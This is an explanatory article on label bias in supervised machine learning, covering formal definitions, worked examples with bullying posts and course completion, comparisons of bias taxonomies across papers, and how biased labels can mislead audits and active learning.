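# Label bias in supervised learning: how systematic error enters through the labels, and how to find and handle it

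## What a label is and what makes it biased

Label bias is systematic error in a dataset's labels that differs between groups of people. In supervised learning, a type of machine learning, a model learns from examples that already have an answer, called a label. Developers use supervised models to select patients for extra care, predict whether a defendant will reoffend and find abusive posts on social media. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) write in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that labels give machine learning a "ground truth" that models learn to replicate. If the labels understate how ill one group of patients is, a model that fits them well will too. Developers usually test the model on more labels from the same source, so the test results can look good despite the error.

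The term "label bias" also has two unrelated meanings. In models that produce a sequence one step at a time, it means a weak ability to revise earlier decisions, as *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) describes. In large language models, it means a tendency to favour certain answer words whatever the question. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a tendency that depends on the length of the answer, and all the models in *RBCorr* (2026) moderately favoured "No" on yes-or-no questions.

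### What the model learns from

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook checks the fairness of its systems. One example is a system that finds posts that break a rule against bullying and harassment. Human annotators read posts and mark each one as violating the rule or not, and that mark is the label. The features are the model's inputs, such as the post's wording. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to bring its outputs as close as possible to the labels. The trained model then scores each new post, and the platform can remove posts whose score passes a threshold. To evaluate the model, developers keep some labelled posts out of training and count how often the model's decisions match the labels on those posts.

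The platform wants to know whether a post breaks the rule, but it only has the opinion of an annotator, who may misunderstand the policy, misread the post, make a slip or be prejudiced. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, call what the model ought to predict the construct of interest, Y*, and the value in the dataset the observed label, Ỹ. For a subset of posts, Bakalar and colleagues also collect the judgement of an expert in the written policy and treat it as the truth. The expert's judgement is probably closer to Y* than an ordinary annotator's label, though it is still a judgement.

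Social scientists have long distinguished between a construct and the observed measure of it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists tend to conflate the two, and that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between them. Nobody can observe a person's socioeconomic status or risk of reoffending directly. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool in the US justice system, therefore defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, so arrest is the observed label for the construct of reoffending.

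Authors disagree about how broadly to define label bias. Bakalar and colleagues use the term only for errors in the labels themselves, not for the choice of outcome. Li and colleagues include that choice, along with uneven measurement and prejudiced judgement, so their definition covers a model that learns from the cost of patients' care rather than their need for it. The wider definition seems more helpful to anyone building a model, because the harm to the people affected is much the same however the error got into the data.

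### Random error and systematic error

Labels can be wrong without being biased. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with a person's height. Each reading from a ruler is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the true height and εₙ is the error in reading number n. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings converges on h. Heights from dating websites behave differently. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study by Toma and colleagues which found that men and women both overstate their height, but that men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles does not remove this error. A researcher who used them to compare the sexes would overstate the difference in average height, however large the sample. The European Food Safety Authority draws the same line for health research: according to EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*,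 a larger study reduces random error, whereas systematic error would be present even in an infinitely large one.

Label noise means labelling error of either sort, random or systematic. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) describes how each affects a model. With random noise, the model needs more examples to reach the same quality, but it can still learn the right dividing line between positive and negative cases. Random noise in the test labels also distorts the measured accuracy. If one in ten test labels is wrong at random, a model that makes no mistakes scores 90%. Systematic error moves the dividing line, and the test results don't show the shift if the test labels contain the same error.

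An intermediate case is noise that is random within each group but heavier in one of them. Petersen and colleagues mention chest X-ray datasets in which the oldest patients had the noisiest labels. They do not count this as label bias, since the model may still learn the right decision boundary for everyone. But it makes comparisons between groups unreliable, because the model will look worse for old patients than it is.

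### A formal definition and its weakness

Li and colleagues write their definition as an inequality. The observed label is biased with respect to the construct of interest if, for some group g₀,

P(Y* = Ỹ | G = g₀) ≠ P(Y* = Ỹ | G ≠ g₀)

where G stands for group membership. In words, the labels are right more often for one group than for everybody else, or less often.

Y* appears on both sides, and it depends on what the model is for. Li and colleagues conclude that data alone cannot establish label bias. Their example is the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census in which the label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men do, and about a tenth of the women. These labels may be accurate as a record of income. But if an employer uses them to measure what people's skills deserve, they are biased, because they reflect historical inequalities that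 lowered women's wages and left them with unpaid domestic work. Petersen and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, that when two groups of patients have different rates of diagnosis, the records alone cannot show whether the groups differ in disease or only in how doctors diagnose them. Finding out requires outside knowledge, for instance from a planned experiment or a closer review of some of the cases.

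The inequality also has a weakness unrelated to missing information. Suppose groups A and B each write 100 posts, 50 posts in each group actually break the bullying rule, and annotators are too strict with A and too lenient with B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless posts with the label "violating" | 10 | 0 |
| Violating posts with the label "harmless" | 0 | 10 |
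| Correct labels | 90 | 90 |
| All posts with the label "violating" | 60 | 40 |

The labels are right 90% of the time in both groups, so by the inequality there is no label bias. But the recorded base rate, the share of a group labeled positive, is 60% in A and 40% in B, when the true rate is 50% in both. A model that learns from these labels will learn that A's posts are 1.5 times as likely as B's to be bullying. Li and colleagues' wording fits this example better than their formula does. They describe a systematic mismatch such that "the relationship underlying the mismatch differs across groups", as it clearly does here.

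The remedy is to look at positive and negative cases separately. Labels are then free of bias if

P(Ỹ | Y*, G) = P(Ỹ | Y*)

so that, given the truth about a post, the author's group makes no further difference to the label. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, use two error rates for each group. One is ε⁺, the chance that a true positive gets a negative label, and the other is ε⁻, the chance that a true negative gets a positive label. Group A has ε⁺ = 0 and ε⁻ = 10/50, or 20%. Group B has ε⁺ = 20% and ε⁻ = 0. The condition fails, as it should.

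The same idea has several names. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) distinguishes noise that depends only on the true label from group-dependent noise, and confusingly uses y* for the observed label. Ceccon and colleagues vary a single error rate in their experiments, the share of a disadvantaged group's positive labels that they flip to negative. Epidemiologists call the misclassification of an outcome non-differential when its sensitivity (1 − ε⁺) and specificity (1 − ε⁻) are the same across the groups being compared; *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* gives a full definition.

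When the groups have the same base rate, this condition is strictly more demanding than equal agreement. When base rates differ, labels can meet this condition without having equal agreement. Suppose annotators miss 20% of violating posts, whoever wrote them, and never flag a harmless one. If half of A's posts and a tenth of B's break the rule, agreement is 90% for A and 98% for B. Defining label bias as unequal agreement would make these labels biased, although the annotators applied the same standard to everyone. For most purposes the condition on Y* is the better definition, because it separates the annotators' behaviour from real differences in what the groups post.

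Another option is to measure the average shift. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) treats the biased label of a job or university applicant as the true label plus a perturbation, and compares the average perturbation for men with that for women. In the bullying example, the average is +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, and the difference of 0.2 equals the false gap between the recorded base rates. This measure captures the direction of the errors, but opposite errors within a group cancel out, so a group with ten errors each way has the same average as a group with none.

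In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) study segmentation, which means marking out the area of an object in an image, such as a skin lesion. Their definition of label bias covers errors whose prevalence or direction depends on the group. They use one measure to estimate how much of the marked area is wrong and another to estimate whether annotators draw the area too large or too small. They warn that a value near zero on the second measure may mean only that errors in the two directions have cancelled out.

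### Fairness measures and the labels behind them

Comparisons between groups often use three measures. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that a model marks positive, which here is the share of violating posts that the system catches. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model marks positive, which here is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. Calibration means that scores agree with outcomes, so about 70% of the posts with a score of 0.7 should break the rule in each group.

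Error rates can mislead even when the labels are perfect. Bakalar and colleagues observe that most posts are obviously harmless ("Happy birthday!") and that no moderation system would remove them, yet they all count in the denominator of the false positive rate. If a group doubles its number of harmless posts by sending more birthday greetings, its false positive rate halves, even though the system treats its borderline posts the same way as before.

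Biased labels do more damage because they can mislead an audit. Suppose a model classifies all 200 posts in the table correctly, and an auditor tests it against the recorded labels. The model appears to catch only 50 of A's 60 "violating" posts, a true positive rate of 83%, but all 40 of B's. It also appears to wrongly flag 10 of B's 60 "harmless" posts, a false positive rate of 17%, but none of A's. The auditor would report disparities in a model that made no errors. A model that copied the annotators exactly would get perfect scores for both groups in the same audit, even though it flagged a fifth of A's truly harmless posts and missed a fifth of B's truly violating ones.

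Li and colleagues found reversals of this kind in two experiments. In the first, they simulated a construct of interest in the Adult data by changing some women's labels from negative to positive until women had the same positive rate as men. They then trained models on the original labels. The models were more accurate for women when judged by those labels, but less accurate for women when judged by the simulated construct. The second experiment used real annotations of tweets. Accuracy seemed higher for tweets in African American English when measured with biased labels, but lower when measured with more careful ones. Li and colleagues had deliberately built a worst case by taking each tweet's biased label from the annotator with the largest disparity between dialects, so the experiment shows that a reversal can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

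Wang and colleagues give a formula for the size of the hidden gap. If a model has the same observed true and false positive rates in two groups, its real true positive rates differ by

|observed true positive rate − observed false positive rate| × |ε⁺ in A − ε⁺ in B|

With observed rates of 90% and 10%, and the label errors in the table, that comes to 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percentage points. The proof assumes that, given the recorded label, the model's output provides no further information about the true label. The faultless model above violates that assumption. The formula therefore suits a model that has learned to reproduce the annotators' errors, but it can mislead when a model's features let it predict the true label despite those errors.

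Label bias can also produce a conflict between fairness measures that would not otherwise exist. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show that calibration is compatible with only a single constraint of equal errors, such as equal false negative rates. The difficulty arises when base rates differ, and lecture notes from CMU, Carnegie Mellon University, give an identity that explains why for yes-or-no decisions:

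FPR = R/(1 − R) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, R is the base rate, and PPV is the share of cases marked positive that really are positive. Suppose a developer wants a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% for both groups in the bullying example. With the recorded base rates of 60% and 40%, the false positive rates have to be 30% for A and about 13% for B. With the true base rate of 50% in both groups, both false positive rates are 20%, so the developer has no trade-off to make.

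## Sorting label bias into types

Error rates for each group measure the size of a label bias but not its cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. A hospital that trains a model to predict the cost of care needs to predict a different outcome, while one that measures the right outcome with a device that works badly on some patients needs a better device. More careful annotators would not help either hospital.

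### Five questions about a dataset

Li and colleagues distinguish three types of label bias: construct gap, label measurement bias and human labelling bias. Their scheme has no separate place for outcomes that exist for only some people, or for labels that come from another model. Five questions cover the whole range:

1. Is the recorded outcome the intended concept?
2. Is the record equally accurate for every group?
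3. Does everyone have a recorded outcome?
4. Did a person judge the outcome, and by what instructions and standard?
5. Did a model produce the label?

The question about the concept comes first because nobody can judge whether a label is accurate before deciding what it should measure. The remaining questions still need answers after a bad answer to one, since a label can have several faults at once. A bad answer suggests label bias but doesn't prove it, because a fault that affects every group alike is not label bias.

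A construct gap occurs when the recorded outcome is a different concept from the intended one. Li and colleagues give two reasons why developers end up with one. Often they reuse data collected for another purpose. For example, the healthcare system records insurance claims meticulously because payment depends on them, so a team that wants to predict illness finds its best data are about spending. In other cases, the goal is too complex to record. A university that wants to admit successful students may settle for predicting their grade point average, which leaves out other kinds of success and may favour some groups of students.

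Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that anyone who uses a recorded outcome as a label assumes something about how it relates to the construct. Developers often leave that assumption unstated. They can make it explicit with the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which they imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and ask what concerns remain. A perfect forecast of grades would still leave the university unsure who will do well after graduation.

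Sometimes the people whom a label describes would define the concept differently from the model's designers, and more data would not settle which definition is right. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for civil servants, gives the hypothetical example of a public health model that predicts "patient wellbeing". The model's designers define wellbeing by disease and hospital admissions. People in deprived areas may define it more by having enough to eat and living without constant stress, and a health policy that follows the designers' definition could leave them worse off.

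Label measurement bias arises when the label measures the right concept, but with an error that differs between groups. Li and colleagues' example is the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood and misses low levels more often in Black patients. Record-keeping can have the same effect. Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019) describes a factory that monitors one group of workers more closely than the rest. Supervisors will see more mistakes in that group even if everyone makes the same number, and the higher count may then seem to justify even closer monitoring.

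The border between these two types is not always clear. Suresh and Guttag note that doctors more often miss or misdiagnose conditions in women when self-reported pain is a symptom. A diagnosis could be seen as a different concept from the disease, or as an uneven measurement of it. A useful check is whether perfect measurement would remove the bias. If every patient had an equally thorough and accurate examination, the diagnoses would match the diseases, so this is label measurement bias. The spending example is the other type, because even perfect records of spending would measure a different concept from the intended one.

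The third question concerns selective labels, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines as labels whose availability depends on an earlier decision, so that they exist only for a non-random part of the population. For example, courts can observe a new arrest before trial only among defendants whom a judge has released. A related problem in medicine, long known as verification bias, arises when only selected patients get the definitive test for a disease.

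Selective labels become label bias only when someone fills in the missing labels, because a missing label is not itself wrong. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) reports that many developers of clinical models give untested patients a negative label. They do this because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction of patients who get a test. But suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients, 20 of them ill, and doctors test 16 of the ill patients in A and 10 in B. With this labeling, even if the test is always right, the records will show 16% of A and 10% of B with the disease. The error rate ε⁺ is then 20% for A and 50% for B, while ε⁻ is zero for both.

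A difference in testing rates does not prove that this has happened, since doctors may test one group more because more of its members are at risk. Chang and colleagues therefore distinguish disparate censorship, which is any difference between the groups' overall testing rates, from undertesting, which is a lower testing rate among patients with the same risk. Equal overall rates can hide undertesting if one group is at higher risk and so should be tested more.

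Human labelling bias comes from the judgements of the people who assign the labels. Li and colleagues cite a study by Otterbacher and colleagues in which people who scored higher on a questionnaire about sexist attitudes were less likely to notice gender bias in image search results. Proving that annotators are the source of a bias is usually hard, because nobody has the right answers. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset that does have them, since it records whether each of 856 students passed an exam. Lenders and Calders had primed annotators in a way that produced bias against male students, then asked them to predict from the students' details who would pass. These predictions serve as the labels, and each can be checked against the student's exam result.

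The question about instructions and standards matters because human labels can go wrong for several reasons. Leslie and colleagues mention annotators who are tired or inattentive, who do not know a group's ways of communicating, or who have different ideas of what counts as harmful. Rest breaks may help with fatigue, but differing ideas of harm call for clearer instructions. Instructions are part of the annotation instrument, along with the questions, answer options and screen layout. There may also be no error to correct, as when two members of a hiring committee disagree about a candidate because they value different things. When both readings are defensible, the disagreement is human label variation.

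*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as measurement and splits the variation in labels into a part due to the item, a part due to the annotator and a remainder. This split can help a team see whether its annotators apply different standards. It is less helpful for finding a prejudice that all the annotators share, since that causes no variation between them.

If a model produced the labels, their bias is of the type that Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, call inherited bias. They describe a smile detector that works less well for some ages and passes that error on to any model that learns from its output. Their definition concerns outputs used as inputs to another model, but the error spreads the same way when developers use the outputs as labels, as when one model draws outlines on medical scans and another learns from them. *Debiased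 Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that errors in labels can bias later analysis even when more than 90% of the labels are correct. Many labelling models were themselves trained on earlier labels, so the first four questions apply to those labels too.

### Why one label can have several faults

Li and colleagues stress that their types are not mutually exclusive. Suppose an employer wants to predict applicants' skill and trains a model on records of which past employees were promoted. Promotion is a different concept from skill, so there is a construct gap. Managers decide who gets promoted, so their prejudices can also add human labelling bias. The two can occur together because choosing an outcome and determining its value for each person are separate steps, and each can introduce bias.

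Fixing one step doesn't fix the other. If the employer uses managers' ratings of skill as the label instead of promotions, the label is closer to the intended concept, but the same managers are still making the judgments. If the employer makes its promotion decisions fair, a promotion may still depend on whether a post was vacant.

Some experimental evidence suggests that specifying the right type of bias helps. Adriaensen and colleagues created artificial datasets in which they controlled the kind and amount of bias, then trained models with a method that takes an explicit description of the bias. When the description was correct, the results came close to those of a model trained on unbiased data. Competing methods generally made the groups' rates of positive predictions more equal but were less accurate on the unbiased data. In another test, the groups really did differ, and methods that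 aimed for equal rates removed the real difference along with the one created by bias.

Adriaensen and colleagues had inserted the bias themselves, so they knew its type and size. On the student data, where the bias came from real annotators, their method still did better than the alternatives but fell further short of a model trained on the exam results. They think the student data probably contained other biases that their description left out.

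### How other classifications divide the same ground

Researchers use the same names for different faults, so a finding about "label bias" or "measurement bias" in one paper may not apply to what another paper calls by that name. Suresh and Guttag list six sources of harm: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, evaluation and deployment bias. Their category of measurement bias covers both features and labels. It includes differences between groups in how data is measured or in its quality, and targets that oversimplify the goal.

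There is a good argument for combining feature bias and label bias. COMPAS uses earlier arrests as a feature, and researchers evaluate it using a new arrest as the label, so uneven policing distorts both. But the two behave differently in testing. Testing against sound labels can reveal the harm a bad feature causes, but if the labels themselves are biased, the test can hide the harm they cause. Adriaensen and colleagues separate the two by using "measurement bias" for features only. Their example is a lender that measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave.

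Hellström and colleagues sort biases by stage, from a biased world through data generation to learning. Data generation includes specification bias (the choice of inputs and target), measurement bias, sampling bias, annotator bias and inherited bias. This order helps a team know when to look for each problem, but it can separate very similar faults. They call prejudice annotator bias when annotators mark loan applications "approve" or "reject" for a new dataset, but historical bias when developers take the same kind of decision from a bank's files. Both can be human labelling bias under Li and colleagues' definition, which is more useful here because in both cases a model would learn a person's prejudiced judgement.

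Hellström and colleagues also discuss arrests under the heading of sampling bias. There tend to be more police where there is more crime, so the number of reported arrests there becomes unfairly high. This classification makes sense if each row of the dataset is a crime and the arrests are a sample of all crimes. If each row is a person and the label is whether the police arrested them, nobody is missing from the sample and the error is in the label.

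Clinical researchers often use "label bias" more narrowly. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, use it only for a biased proxy target. They list differences in how hospitals measure that target across groups under measurement bias. They tried the checklist on four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and found concerns with all four targets. Readmission measures how much hospital care people use, and people who have trouble getting care may use less than they need. There was also no standard definition of an "unplanned" readmission, and some institutions counted admissions through the emergency department instead. Readmission could therefore be both a poor proxy for need and unevenly measured.

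Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, define labelling bias as a measurement bias in outcomes that can come from human error or inadequate proxies. They discuss pulse oximetry as an example of measurement bias in general, while Li and colleagues use it as an example of label bias. Both can be right, because the oximeter reading is a feature if a model uses it to predict something else and a label if the model predicts oxygen levels.

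| Classification | Poor stand-in outcome | Right outcome, uneven measurement | Biased human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Construct gap | Label measurement bias | Human labelling bias |
| Suresh and Guttag | Measurement bias | Measurement bias | Measurement bias |
| Hellström and colleagues | Specification bias | Measurement bias | Annotator bias, or historical bias for past decisions |
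| Leslie and colleagues | Label choice bias or measurement bias | Measurement bias | Annotation bias |
| Wang, Landers and colleagues | Label bias | Measurement bias | No separate category |
| Kulkarni and Visweswaran | Labelling bias | Measurement bias | Labelling bias |
| Guerdan and colleagues | Outcome measurement error | Outcome measurement error | Outcome measurement error |

The word "proxy" causes similar confusion. Ceccon and colleagues use it for features that reveal a person's group, such as a name on a CV that suggests the applicant's gender. A proxy label is an outcome used in place of another, and it may reveal nothing about anyone's group.

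Guerdan and colleagues distinguish fewer ways a label can mismeasure a construct than Li and colleagues do, but more ways earlier decisions can affect outcomes. One of their categories, intervention effects, does not fit neatly under any of the five questions. Suppose a hospital enrols its sickest patients in an effective care programme. Its records will correctly show that many of them stayed well. A model trained on those records may rate similar patients as low risk, even though they would do badly without the programme. The hospital could call this a construct gap, because it wants to know the risk without the programme, or a case of selective labels, because nobody observed what would have happened to the enrolled patients without it.

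Guerdan and colleagues say this problem arises only when a decision can change the outcome. An annotator's label does not change the post, so a team that labels posts can focus on measurement error. A hospital, court or lender also has to consider earlier decisions.

### Accurate records of an unjust world

A label can be accurate and still reflect an injustice. Suresh and Guttag use the term historical bias for harm that would arise even if the data were perfectly measured and sampled. In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that showed women in 5% of its pictures would match that figure but could reinforce a stereotype. Google has since changed its search to show more women.

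*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) separates two mismatches that people often call "biased data". "Statistical bias" is a systematic difference between the data and the world as it is, and "societal bias" is a difference between the world as it is and the world as it should be. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) illustrates this with redlining, a form of racial discrimination in housing. Redlining changed where people live, which is societal bias. A dataset that also records some people's housing wrongly has statistical bias as well.

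Whether historical bias counts as label bias depends on Y*. Adriaensen and colleagues describe a group that has fewer jobs and lower incomes because of discrimination, so its members default on loans more often. The lender recorded these defaults correctly. The labels are accurate if the lender wants to predict who will default next year, but biased if it wants to predict who would default in a world without discrimination. Similarly, the income labels in the Adult dataset have a construct gap only when they are used to measure the income people's skills deserve.

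Distinguishing recording errors from societal bias matters because they need different evidence. A better instrument or a second expert can expose a wrong record. Nobody can collect outcomes from a world without discrimination, so any estimate of them rests on assumptions about what discrimination changed and by how much. Some of those assumptions are moral. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) uses the term "life's bias" for influences that make people's actual abilities differ from their potential, and argues that these influences can be just or unjust. Calling the resulting gap a societal bias requires a view about how the world should be. Even a perfect count of crimes would depend on what the law defines as a crime.

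Researchers disagree about where to correct an injustice that the data record accurately. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues that the model should predict the world as it is, and that the correction belongs in the rule that turns predictions into decisions. Adriaensen and colleagues offer a way to change the prediction itself, so that a lender can give more opportunities to people whose incomes are low because of past discrimination. Hellström and colleagues say the answer depends on the model's purpose. A model that forecasts whether a bank will approve an application should reproduce the bank's prejudices, but a model that advises the bank should not.

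A lender that corrects its decision rule can accept a higher risk for some applicants and still know roughly how many defaults to expect. But this works only if there is a separate decision to correct and someone willing to correct it. An image search shows its ranking directly to the user, so its developers have to decide what the ranking itself should look like.

### The questions applied to five cases

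For offensive posts, the annotators are the measuring instrument, so the answers about accuracy and human judgement describe the same fault.

| Label and intended concept | Right concept? | Equally accurate? | Recorded for everyone? | Human judgement? | Model output? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, for what skills deserve | No | No known problem | Yes | Partly, as managers set pay | No | Construct gap, possibly human labelling bias |
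| Pulse oximeter reading, for blood oxygen | Yes | No, worse on darker skin | Yes, among monitored patients | No | No | Label measurement bias |
| New arrest, for reoffending | No | No, as policing varies | No, only after release | Partly, as officers decide | No | Construct gap, label measurement bias, selective labels, possibly human labelling bias |
| Annotator's mark, for an offensive post | Yes | No, worse for African American English | Yes | Yes | No | Human labelling bias |
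| Machine-drawn outline, for the true outline on a scan | Yes | Unknown until someone checks | Yes | Only if someone corrects it | Yes | Possible inherited bias |

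## Telling label bias from sampling bias and feature bias

A model can work badly for one group even if every label is right. The dataset may include too few members of the group (sampling bias), or one of the model's inputs may be less accurate for them (feature bias). *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes label bias as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, and feature bias as often easier to deal with. Developers need to know which bias a model has, because the remedy for one can make another worse.

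### One course, two groups

Suppose the provider of an online course wants to predict which applicants will finish it, using records of 1,000 past students from each of two groups, A and B. The label is whether the student finished, and the only feature is the score on an entrance test. Half of each group scores high. Half of the high scorers and a tenth of the low scorers finish, so each group has 300 finishers and a true base rate of 30%.

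Sampling bias arises if the provider collects data on only 100 students from B. If it picks them at random, the estimate of B's base rate still centres on 30%, but the 95% margin of error, which is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / n) for n students, grows from about 3 percentage points to about 9. If the provider holds out a fifth of the data for testing, the test includes only 20 students from B and has a margin of about 20 points. Such a test can't show whether the model works for B, but anyone who calculates the margin will notice the problem. The provider can fix it by collecting data on more students from B. Reweighting the 100 students so that each counts ten times gives B more influence on the model, but the estimate still comes from 100 people.

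A sample can also come from the wrong population. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* mentions the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which estimates the risk that defendants pose. Its developers used a sample of 452 people in Ohio, but by 2018 jurisdictions across the US had adopted the system.

Now suppose the provider has all 1,000 students from each group, but the entrance test scores some B students too low. Of the 500 B students who should score high, 200 get a low score, perhaps because the questions use unfamiliar idioms, and half of those 200 finish the course. The labels are correct. A model that uses only the score learns that 17% of low scorers finish, the average over both groups. The actual rates are 21% for B's recorded low scorers and 10% for A's. The model therefore predicts that 27% of B and 33% of A will finish. Testing the model on held-out data exposes this error, because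 the labels show that 30% of each group finish.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* recommends giving the model each person's group, or fitting a separate model for each group. Its example is a risk model that uses past drug arrests. Black defendants are more likely than white ones to be arrested for the same drug offences, so a model given a defendant's race can learn to give those arrests less weight. In the course example, a model given the group predicts the right average for both A and B, but it can't identify the strong students among B's low scorers. If the provider admits only high scorers, it will admit 250 of A's 300 finishers but only 150 of B's, and it needs a better test to find the others. If the test had instead taken ten points off everyone in B, the model could have added them back.

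As an example of label bias, suppose the test is accurate, but a third of B's finishers are recorded as dropouts because a partner site lost their certificates. The recorded base rate for B is then 20%. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 students and a quarter of a point with 100,000, so more data only makes the provider more confident in the wrong number. A model that knows the group predicts 20% for B, and this prediction looks correct on held-out data because the labels come from the same records.

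The remedy for feature bias makes the predictions for B worse here. A model that uses only the score predicts 25% for both groups. Adding group membership lowers B's average prediction to 20%, further from the true 30%, but the change looks like an improvement on the held-out test. The provider has to correct the labels, or check a sample of them against better evidence such as the course's own activity logs.

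### When sampling depends on the outcome

Random sampling preserves the base rate, but sampling that depends on the outcome shifts it. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) uses the term "sample bias" for sampling that is uneven across both groups and outcomes. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives a possible example from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority's system led to false fraud accusations against thousands of parents. The system's data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people were more likely to report foreigners, the data would contain too many of the foreigners who committed fraud and too few of the Dutch citizens who did. Selective labels are a related problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed.

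Favier and colleagues compare the mathematics of the two biases. Outcome-dependent sampling multiplies a group's odds:

recorded odds = true odds × P(in dataset | positive) / P(in dataset | negative)

Label bias changes the rates themselves, in a straight line. If r is the true rate, then

recorded rate = (1 − ε⁺) × r + ε⁻ × (1 − r)

where ε⁺ and ε⁻ are the group's label error rates. Both formulas hold at each value of the features, provided that the sampling or the label errors depend only on group and outcome.

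Sampling bias can produce the same base rate as label bias. Suppose the dataset includes all 700 of B's dropouts but only 175 of its 300 finishers. The recorded rate is then 175/875, or 20%, the same as with the lost certificates.

| Group B | Truth | A third of finishers labelled as dropouts | Only 175 of 300 finishers in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who finish | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| High scorers who finish | 50% | 33% | 37% |
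| Low scorers who finish | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| Students with a high score | 50% | 50% | 45% |

The completion rates of high scorers differ by only 4 points, which is within the margin of error of nearly 5 points for about 400 high scorers. The share of students with a high score is a better clue because label errors don't change the features. The provider can compare the scores in the dataset with those of everyone who took the entrance test.

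A developer who confuses label bias with sampling bias may apply the wrong correction. Favier and colleagues prove that after outcome-dependent sampling, even the true model can predict different average rates for the groups in the sample. In the example, the true completion rates are 50% for high scorers and 10% for low scorers. They give an average of 28% for the 875 students from B, against 30% for A, because the sample has too few high scorers from B. Forcing the averages to match would make the model worse. With the lost certificates, the true model predicts an average of 30% for both groups.

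The diagnosis also depends on assumptions about the real world. Favier and colleagues construct a dataset in which women's rate of positive labels is two-thirds of men's at every level of education. Label bias could explain this if men and women with the same level of education really have the same rate. If men and women instead have the same rate overall, label errors that don't depend on education couldn't have produced the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) similarly notes that measurement bias and historical bias can leave very similar patterns in the data but call for different corrections. A sensitivity analysis can show how much the conclusion changes under different assumptions.

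### When more data from a group helps

Even with sound labels, more data from a group doesn't always make a model more accurate on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on digit images, chest X-rays, skin lesion images and online comments. They kept the amount of fine-tuning data fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. The X-ray model was as accurate on older patients when none of its fine-tuning data came from them as when all of it did. But the skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

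How differently the model already represented the groups internally was a better guide to which groups would benefit than their scarcity in the earlier training data or the model's initial accuracy on them. Neither of those was a reliable predictor. All the models had first trained on a random sample of the full dataset, so most would already have trained on members of every group, which may explain some of the small effects.

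Li and colleagues asked what happens when developers collect more data and the labels are biased. They used active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which items annotators should label next, and compared five strategies:

- Random sampling chooses any unlabelled item.
- Uncertainty sampling chooses the item whose label the model is least sure of.
- Adaptive sampling draws extra items from the group for which the model currently performs worse.
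- Adaptive sampling with uncertainty chooses the least certain items from that group.
- Fair active learning balances uncertainty against the expected improvement in a fairness measure.

On the Adult data, Li and colleagues began with the labels of five women and five men and added one person at a time, up to 200 labels. On a set of 1,471 tweets, they began with ten labels and added ten in each of 60 rounds. They repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data. They trained the models only on the observed labels but scored them on both the observed and the reference labels.

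As fair active learning collected more labels on the Adult data, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank when measured against the observed labels but grew when measured against the reference labels. The gap in true positive rates also seemed to improve at first, so a developer might have stopped after about 80 new labels, thinking the method had worked, while the gap measured against the reference labels was getting worse. Similarly, with uncertainty sampling on the tweets, the accuracy gap between tweets in African American English and other tweets approached zero when measured against the observed labels but widened when measured against the reference labels.

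The observed labels made men seem worse off when women were worse off by the reference labels, so a strategy that favours the disadvantaged group would have collected more data on men. The observed labels also made comparisons between strategies unreliable. On the Adult data, uncertainty sampling looked the fairest by the observed labels but was the least fair by the reference labels.

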